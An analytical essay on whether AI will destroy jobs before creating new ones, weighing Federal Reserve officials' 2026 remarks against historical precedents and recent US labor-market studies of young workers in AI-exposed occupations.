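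Warsh gave a speech on the subject in San Francisco on November 16. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, observed that Warsh spent more time on the downsides than in previous speeches. Warsh said Board staff had begun using simplified models to generate scenarios, and he outlined three.

In the most favorable scenario, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In the displacement scenario, growth is still above its long-run average, but AI replaces some workers instead of complementing them. Obstacles that slow people's moves into new jobs help push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the bust scenario, AI disappoints investors, stock prices fall and the economy slows. Warsh said the economy would eventually recover, but without the productivity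 gains.

The displacement scenario resembles Cook's warning. But Warsh spoke of "a more notable rise in unemployment" when describing the bust, so he apparently thinks more people could lose their jobs if AI fails than if it succeeds. The difference matters to the Fed because lower interest rates are meant to treat the drop in total spending that a bust would cause, whereas Cook was worried about unemployment that rises while the economy is growing well.

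Cook and Warsh may also differ over slack. Economists usually count unemployment above the level consistent with full employment as slack. Cook said that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean more slack. Inquisitr and EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) both paraphrase Warsh on this point rather than quote him, so the difference could be one of wording.

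Like Cook, Warsh was careful to say that he was not predicting anything. He called the scenarios illustrative and said that many others were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

Throughout the speech he said "SI," for "super intelligence," where Cook had said AI. The Fed adopted the term after President Trump signed an executive order on September 29 to replace "artificial intelligence." The White House announced the order in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order covers federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

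The new name can mislead readers because AI companies normally use "superintelligence" for something more advanced, typically a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The order applies the name to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Warsh's "SI-driven expansion" therefore doesn't require a more powerful technology than the one Cook discussed. Agencies have also applied the order inconsistently. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects listed still had "AI" in their descriptions.

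### The task force conference

Warsh gave the speech at a conference for the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, one of five groups created to advise the committee that sets interest rates. Executives, economists and university leaders discussed how quickly businesses are adopting AI and how it will affect the economy, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). Warsh has asked the task forces for recommendations by the end of the year but has said some may be late.

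Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helps lead the task force, predicted that AI's economic effects would disappoint both utopians and doomers. In *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026), he divides the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing. He argues that regulation and weak competition hold back the slow-changing industries, so AI will not eliminate many jobs there or raise productivity much.

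This is a serious argument against very large job losses, because the slow-changing industries are a big part of the economy. It is weaker against Cook, because she never said how large the losses would be, and programmers work largely in the industries that Andreessen expects to change fast. If he is right, hospitals and schools would keep hiring and could take in some displaced workers once they had the right qualifications. But prices in those industries would also fall less, leaving households less money to spend on new products and services.

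Other speakers offered evidence of faster change. Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that software for transcribing appointments saves some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This is some evidence against Andreessen's division of industries, since he considers health care one of the resistant ones. It doesn't necessarily mean that jobs will disappear, because doctors can use the time to see more patients, and Wexler described it as a relief to them.

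Max Levchin, head of the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing a new feature by 80 percent. At that rate, Affirm would have to develop five times as many features to keep the same number of engineers busy. Cook raised the same question about demand for cheaper software in 2024, using an example with a much smaller saving.

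Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, said the number of new businesses starting on its platform each week had doubled in a year. If those businesses hire, new jobs could arrive sooner than Cook fears. But the number of new businesses is a poor guide to the number of new jobs. Startups are more willing than established companies to let AI work on its own, and Brown notes that this could allow them to grow with fewer employees.

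The economist Chad Jones, another member of the task force, attended but did not speak. He is on leave from Stanford at the AI company Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) describes an example from his writing in which AI helps radiologists find lumps in X-rays but also produces false alarms that people have to check. This new work arrives with the technology instead of years later. Unfortunately for displaced workers, most of it goes to people who are already radiologists.

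### Where the views part

The Fed officials disagree less about the order of losses and gains than the headlines suggest. Waller allows for short-run costs, and Barr expects some painful disruption even in his base case. None of them argued that new jobs would come first. The alternative to Cook's order is Warsh's most favorable scenario, in which job creation keeps up with displacement and so keeps the country close to full employment. The officials disagree more deeply about whether new jobs would ever make up for the losses. Cook has no doubt that AI will bring new occupations, while Barr takes seriously a future in which many people never find work again.

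Much depends on how fast businesses adopt AI. Andreessen expects regulation to slow them down. In a CNBC report cited by EconoTimes, Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan said that 72 percent of current tasks appeared exposed to AI, other software and some robotics, but that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than the technology was advancing. Barr thought AI might spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, which would leave workers less time to adapt.

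The figures Barr cited show why people can disagree about the pace. In a Census Bureau survey from December 2025, 17 percent of businesses said they used AI, compared with 88 percent in a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey asked mostly large firms and counted any that used AI in at least one part of the business. Most of those were still experimenting. Neither number measures how much work AI has taken over, which matters most for displacement.

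Fed officials also disagree about what governments should do. Waller would let the disruption run its course. Cook thinks education and workforce policy may suit the problem better than interest rates, and Barr wants society to start preparing now. But Barr also said the record of past efforts to help workers through such transitions "is not encouraging." That is a problem for both his position and Cook's, because education and workforce policy may not help much if training works badly.

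In Congress, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning a more automatic response, CFO Dive reported in March. One of his two proposed bills would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining. The other would trigger action across the government if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. The trigger requires no forecast, which should appeal to anyone who agrees with Barkin, but it could miss much of what Cook described. In the earlier illustration, higher job loss alone raised unemployment only to 5.3 percent, too low to set off the trigger. The bill would also miss people who stop looking for work, because they aren't counted as unemployed.

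## Whether earlier technologies destroyed jobs before creating them

Waller said that with every innovation some jobs disappear and new ones appear. The historical evidence mostly supports this over several decades, but Cook's warning concerns the years between the job losses and the new jobs, and the evidence on those years is less complete. Nobody measured unemployment nationally during the Industrial Revolution, and a census taken every ten years can miss three years of high unemployment.

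### British industrialization

The best-known precedent concerns pay rather than jobs. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent, closing much but not all of the gap. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in an 1845 book.

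| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and therefore profitable. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century the country had enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. In this account, wages lagged because investment had to catch up, not because new occupations had yet to appear. His model also does not include unemployment. The pause in wage growth therefore fits Cook's general worry that a technology's harms can arrive before its benefits, but it is not evidence that jobs disappeared first.

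Some economic historians think the pause was much smaller than Allen found. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the 46 percent by Allen's method and got 39. He also pointed out that the 12 percent comes from an older wage series, and that Allen's preferred cost-of-living index gives 18 percent. Together, these corrections reduce the gap from 34 percentage points to 21.

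Crafts's main objection is about which prices wages are compared with. Workers care what their wages will buy, while employers compare wages with the price of what they sell. British cotton goods were quickly getting cheaper, so wages rose faster relative to the prices of British products than to the cost of living. Measured against product prices, wages rose 65 percent from 1780 to 1850, while output per worker rose 54 percent. By this measure, workers as a group kept their share of national income. Crafts is more surprised by how slowly productivity grew, at a little under 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830.

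Historians also disagree about the wage data. Crafts cites two series in which real earnings rose by 35 and 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and he sees no good reason to prefer either. The lower figure comes from *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018). Historians usually estimate annual income by multiplying a day's wage by 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments made between 1260 and 1850 to men hired by the year, and added the value of their board and lodging. They concluded that the working year had lengthened to well over 300 days by the Industrial Revolution, so incomes rose partly because people worked more. But these payments don't show what happened to people who lost their jobs, who matter most for Cook's question.

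Many of those people were women who spun yarn at home. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimated that it employed up to 20 percent of women and children. Spinning machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

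Schneider had no unemployment statistics, so he used more than 200 written sources. He compared the writer Arthur Young's travel notes from around 1770 with an 1834 Poor Law Commission survey of parishes. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, but half did by 1834. The spinning factories had created jobs, but in 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those jobs went to men and boys.

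This is much closer to what Cook described. The losses came first, and the shortage of work lasted into at least the 1830s, longer than many of the spinners' working lives. Schneider can't say how many women were unemployed, and some of the shortage may have had other causes, such as population growth of more than 1 percent a year, which increased competition for farm work. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

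The same industry also provides an example of job gains coming before job losses. According to Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, cheap factory yarn caused demand for hand-loom weavers to rise sharply in the 1780s, because somebody had to turn the yarn into cloth, and their earnings rose. Poverty and unemployment came later, as mills adopted power looms.

The economic historian Hillary Vipond traced Victorian bootmaking through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911, according to her summary in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). As sewing machines and factories took over, 152,000 artisans' jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, but young men stopped entering the old trade.

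Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, reports that the counties of Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half of the new jobs, whereas the old ones had been spread across England. Vipond told the newsletter that she thinks the slow pace of change was a big part of why older workers got through it. An industry can shrink an occupation over several decades by not replacing people who retire, but it can't do so in three years without layoffs.

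### Telephone operators

Until the 1910s, people made telephone calls through an operator, usually a young woman, who plugged a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of the US network with mechanical switches and dial telephones. It converted one city or exchange at a time, which gave economists something close to an experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, more than 14 years before Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did so in March 1939.

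Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. They used complete census records to follow two groups. The first was each new generation of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. The second was women who were already operators. Many of them had changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them from one census to the next.

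The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, eliminating about 2 percent of young women's jobs. Because turnover was high, the change may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 percentage points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8.

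Women who already worked as operators did worse. Ten years later, those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch made them about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the operators accurately. Automation nearly abolished a major entry-level job and the next generation found work anyway, but the women whose jobs disappeared were often still worse off a decade later. Both are true because the new jobs went mainly to different women.

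The finding about later generations does not settle the question of timing. The estimated change in the share of young women at work is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. The lost operator jobs came to less than 0.7 points, so the data can't quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced them. The estimate also averages over cities that the census counted at different times after the switch, so if employment fell for a year and then recovered, the drop would barely show.

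A small survey by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of those with new jobs had first been unemployed for a time, and earned less than before.

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper calls could not have increased hiring, because AT&T did not pass on its savings and telephone rates usually went up after a switch. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers may have already wanted stenographers but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. If so, the new jobs met existing demand and did not depend on a new invention.

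That recovery depended on the state of the economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The slow pace of the change also helped. Feigenbaum and Gross noted in an earlier paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s and AT&T took nearly a century to automate fully, so the country absorbed a long series of local shocks. AI software can reach every city on the same day, although businesses may still take years to reorganize around it.

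### Technology and total hours worked

Case studies can't show what happens to the whole economy, because jobs lost in one industry may reappear in another that nobody is studying. Macroeconomists instead ask whether total hours worked rise or fall after technology improves. Such improvements are hard to identify, because output per hour also rises in ordinary booms, when firms run their machines longer and people work harder. A researcher who mistook a boom for better technology would conclude that technology creates jobs.

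The economist Jordi Galí proposed a way around this in 1999. He assumed that only technology can permanently change productivity, measured as output per hour. He then used a statistical model of productivity and hours worked to separate lasting changes in productivity from temporary ones, and treated the lasting ones as changes in technology. He found that hours worked fell at first after technology improved.

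Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology directly. They took the growth in output that more labor and capital could not explain, then corrected it for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, for imperfect competition and economies of scale, and for the effects of combining data from different industries. They found that when technology improved, the use of labor and capital fell sharply and business investment also fell, while output changed little. Labor and capital use took several years to return to normal, and by then output had risen strongly.

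They suggest that slow-moving prices could explain the pattern. A window maker might sell 1,000 windows a month and need 5,000 hours of labor to make them. Suppose new equipment cuts the labor per window by 4 percent. If the company keeps its price the same for a year, it will probably still sell about 1,000 windows a month but need only 4,800 hours. Once it lowers the price, sales grow and hours recover.

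These results support Cook's order of events, but the reason for them fits the rest of her argument less well. In the window example, hours fall because spending has not kept up with what the economy can produce, not because workers have the wrong skills. The drop that Basu and colleagues measured may therefore be partly slack, which lower interest rates can reduce, rather than the kind of unemployment that Cook doubted the Fed could relieve.

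Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson came to the opposite conclusion in *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*, that hours worked rise after technology improves. They used an earlier version of Basu and colleagues' technology series, so the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups modeled hours.

In models like Galí's, the answer has often depended on how the researcher enters hours per person. Fernald explains in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements* that hours rise after a technology improvement if the researcher enters their level, and fall if the researcher enters the change from one period to the next. Suppose productivity grows fast for twenty years while people happen to work long hours because of the population's age mix. Using the level of hours can make this coincidence look like an effect of technology.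 Using changes mostly avoids that problem, but risks discarding real information about slow movements in hours.

Fernald addressed this by allowing for breaks in the trend of productivity growth, such as the American slowdown of the early 1970s and the revival of the mid-1990s. With the breaks included, hours worked fall sharply after a technological improvement, whichever way the researcher enters hours in the model. Fernald is not neutral, since he is one of the three economists whose finding was in dispute, but the breaks are well known and leaving them out is hard to justify. On balance, the evidence favors an initial fall in hours.

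However, this evidence is about ordinary improvements. The models average the effects of every advance in the postwar American economy, including better seeds and faster warehouses, and most of those advances were not designed to replace people. The models also measure hours worked, which can fall without a rise in unemployment if firms cut overtime.

### The late 1990s

The late 1990s are the most encouraging modern precedent. As American businesses adopted computers and the internet, productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to more than 2.5 percent in the second half of the 1990s. Unemployment meanwhile fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000.

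If the new technology reduced the need for labor at first, as the work of Galí and of Basu and colleagues would suggest, other forces more than made up for it. Companies were spending heavily on computers, software and networks, and rising stock prices encouraged households to spend too. The Fed under Alan Greenspan also let unemployment fall further than many economists thought safe, because he believed faster productivity growth would hold down inflation.

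So job losses do not have to come first, even when a general-purpose technology is spreading quickly. Computers could still have displaced workers while unemployment was low, but people who lost their jobs were looking for new ones in an unusually good market. After the technology boom collapsed, unemployment climbed to 6.3 percent by June 2003 while productivity kept growing fast. In that episode the job gains came before the losses, as in Warsh's bust scenario.

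### What losing a job costs

Cook also claimed that the transition could cause hardship for many workers and their families. The evidence for this is much stronger, because researchers can follow the same people for years in government records. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling companies. Years later these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than if they had kept their jobs. Their pay had begun to fall before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at a similar company.

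Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate the earnings men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses by 5 percent a year. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

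These figures cover only men under 50 who had been with their employer for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012), a summary of the research. Such workers often have skills and seniority that are worth less elsewhere. A recent graduate who can't find a first job in programming has no such skills or seniority to lose, though a bad start to a career can also do lasting harm.

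Recessions make the losses worse partly because employers hire fewer people, offer lower pay and ask for more qualifications, as Equitable Growth (2021), a research organization, explains. But economists do not fully understand why the losses are so large. Davis and von Wachter found that a standard model of job search produces losses only a quarter as large as the real ones, and that the model's losses hardly vary with the state of the economy.

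The standard model doesn't account for the many people who have to change occupation. Workers who do so after a layoff initially lose more than twice as much as those who return to the same line of work. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* builds this difference into a model and comes much closer to the real figures. A translator whose occupation is shrinking is more likely to have to switch than a factory worker whose employer had a bad year. The 1.4-year figure may therefore be too low for people whom AI displaces, even if unemployment stays where it was when Cook spoke.

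In a comment on this research, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argued that creative destruction is very costly unless the Fed and other authorities can keep the labor market strong, and that the country had not had such a market since 2000. That is fair, but a strong market only halves the cost, and Cook's scenario doesn't guarantee one. If AI pushed unemployment up, the first workers to lose their jobs would search in a decent market, but later ones would face a worse one.

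### Whole economies and particular workers

Particular workers and places have repeatedly lost jobs before new ones appeared. Often the gains never reached them, because the new jobs went to younger people or to other towns. This is enough to make Cook's sentence about hardship true, even if total employment never fell.

The case for the whole economy is weaker. Research on hours suggests that work dips for a few years after a typical technological improvement, but the late 1990s show that strong spending can hide or outweigh the dip. Only the decline of hand spinning comes close to a national loss of work that new jobs did not replace for a generation or more. Schneider acknowledges that this was an extreme case, since few technologies have replaced so much work so completely. He thinks it was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial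 level until the 1980s. If he is right, the usual account of a painful transition followed by recovery is too optimistic for the worst case.

The mild version of Cook's warning, in which unemployment rises by a percentage point or two for a couple of years, is the hardest to check against the distant past, because neither the parish survey of 1834 nor a census taken every ten years could have detected such a rise.

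## What the labor market of 2025 and 2026 shows

In Washington in February, Cook cited weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates as signs that AI had begun to reorganize work. Both trends are real, but employers also had other reasons to hire fewer coders and recent graduates, and some of those reasons arose before AI could do much of the work.

### Coders and recent graduates

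The US had fewer software developers at the start of 2024 than at the start of 2018, according to ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP. AI probably had little to do with that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that AI systems scored only 4.4 percent on tests of software engineering in 2023, before reaching 71.7 percent in 2024.

Tech companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, as the dispute over Block's layoffs showed. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and higher rates hurt companies that spend investors' money for years before making a profit. A tax change that same year stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. All three would have reduced programmer hiring in 2023 even without AI.

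More recent reports on software developers conflict. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in June 2026 that their employment had kept growing, according to HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* (2026). In August, unemployment rose in the broad group of professional occupations that includes developers, though one month of data may be noise. Total employment in an occupation can also grow while employment among its youngest workers falls.

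The Miami Herald reported that the New York Fed put unemployment at 5.6 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27, when the national rate was 4.2 percent. For most of the past few decades, recent graduates had a lower rate than the country as a whole. The newspaper also gave a rate of 8.3 percent for all of Generation Z, but that is less informative because young people nearly always have higher unemployment than older people.

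A general fall in hiring could explain much of this. KPMG's *Hiring suffers a blow* (2026) described a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which employers rarely lay off or hire workers. Such a market favors people who already have jobs over those looking for their first. Goldman Sachs (2026) attributed the slowdown in job growth since mid-2025 to a steep drop in immigration and to uncertainty about tariffs, which made employers less confident. Neither cause involves AI. However, the Miami Herald cited a June survey in which one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. An employer that replaced a single role would count toward that third, so the survey can't show how many jobs were involved.

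### A payroll study of young workers

A general fall in hiring should hurt young people in every occupation, whereas AI should hurt them mainly in occupations exposed to it. Brynjolfsson and other Stanford economists looked for this difference in ADP's payroll records. They published their results in August 2025 and revised them in August 2026 with data through June.

Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings that other researchers had made with the AI model GPT-4, and divided the occupations into five groups. The most exposed group includes software development, and the least exposed includes manual labor and cleaning. They then compared how employment of workers of different ages had changed in each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

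Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would be at 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a 19 percent shortfall, because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Only about half of the shortfall is an actual decline, and the rest is missed growth.

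Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent, within the range for less exposed jobs. The shortfall for young workers has also widened. By the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by letting more go. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing a job has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in others. Similarly, young men stopped entering bootmaking in the Victorian era. Among telephone operators, by contrast, women already in the job suffered most.

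Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes estimates for each occupation of how often users delegate tasks to Claude and how often they work on tasks with it. In occupations where delegation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age. More collaborative use went with slightly higher growth for workers over 40. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no reason to expect it from interest rates or tariffs. Starting salaries for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI, so employers seem to have adjusted hiring rather than pay.

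All this is compatible with stable total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations at the start. An 11 percent fall in the number of young workers in those two groups removes at most about 0.6 percent of the sample's jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed group it grew by 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job displacement as the first of their six findings.

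### Objections to the study

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them. They mainly used a second sample of firms, which goes back to 2018. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, with 95 percent margins of error calculated from the standard errors they report.

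| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations hurt most by expensive borrowing are in fields such as construction, where AI can do little, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. This argument is good but incomplete, because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss what higher rates did to software firms. Overhiring in tech is easier to dismiss as a general explanation, because leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap and leaving out tech companies shrinks it only a little.

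Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The two interpretations are hard to distinguish because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves few graduate jobs untouched by AI to serve as a comparison. But the pattern also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, which favors the AI explanation.

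Other economists have pointed out that exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree. Exposed jobs for young people boomed early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline undid the boom, returning these jobs by November 2022 to their relative position in 2018 and 2019. If the end of the boom fully explained the decline, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

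Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Using online professional profiles and job postings, they found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated this method as closely as the ADP records allowed and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. No one has explained why the two data sources give different results, so remote work remains a plausible part of the cause.

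Employment would also fall, whether or not AI played any part, if exposed young people happened to work for struggling companies. The first version of the study led with an estimate that accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and it found a 13 percent decline. After improving how they matched job titles to occupations, the economists found that the within-firm estimates were less stable but still showed a decline. They now lead with the simpler 19 percent figure, which doesn't account for differences between firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, they acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

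The last objection is that ADP's clients don't represent the whole country, since they are larger than the average firm and more of their staff work in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. Young people whom large firms no longer hire may also be finding similar jobs at small firms that ADP doesn't cover.

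Entry-level hiring in office work has therefore probably declined, and AI is probably one of the causes. The national effect is likely much smaller than 19 percent.

### Studies that find little effect

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there was about one job opening for each unemployed person, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs was close to its highest in decades. McCrory also compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate, and found that unemployment had not worsened for the most exposed workers relative to the least exposed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

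McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. Every job in the Labor Department's catalog includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and people who know a subject well get better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's employer has an interest in reassuring the public, but he was not repeating a company line. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years.

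Other researchers have found similar results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. They also found no increase in exposure among the unemployed.

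These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies unemployed people by the last job they held. A graduate who has never had a job therefore has no occupation in the statistics, and one who wanted to be an analyst but waits tables counts as an employed waiter. If employers stopped hiring beginners, a comparison of unemployment across occupations would miss most of the damage. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among exposed workers, but suggestive evidence of slower hiring of the young. McCrory likewise thought weak hiring of young people in exposed roles was worth watching but hard to separate from remote work and the post-pandemic slowdown, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). The unemployment studies are better evidence against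 the claim that AI is putting large numbers of experienced workers out of their jobs.

In May, Cook cited the Federal Reserve Banks' 2025 Small Business Credit Survey, in which most small firms said AI had not changed their labor costs. But the smallest firms are the least likely to use AI. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), more than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expected to be using it within six months, while growth in AI use had slowed at those with fewer than ten. The credit survey also predates current AI systems. And a firm whose labor costs haven't changed may still have passed over a junior applicant and spent the money on senior staff.

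In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists studied more than 800 occupations and found that AI was hurting entry-level workers most but had a relatively small effect on the labor market as a whole, according to City AM's *Goldman*. Kelly Education, a staffing company, reported from the study that US call center employment was 39 percent below its historical trend. It also reported that in the US, Canada and France, 10 percent more exposure to AI was associated with annual headcount growth only 0.1 percentage points lower. The economists wrote that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

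### What layoff counts measure

Reporters often quote a different kind of number, the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts these cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. In January and February 2026, employers blamed AI for 12,304 cuts, according to CFO Dive. The record came in May, Lichtenberg reported, and the lowest month of the year so far was October. The headline of CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's latest report, describes a 16-fold surge in AI layoffs in November.

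| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| May | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large companies dominate the count, so it swings widely. Its thirtyfold change between May and October does not reflect a similar change in AI's ability to do people's work. The count also doesn't show when jobs are lost, because a company announces its cuts on one day but may make them over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation, according to CFi.CN.

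Challenger counted 142,393 AI layoffs in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 13,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman Sachs keeps a similar count and found 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total from 2023 through that October was about 193,000. The two counts roughly agree, but probably because both rely on what companies say.

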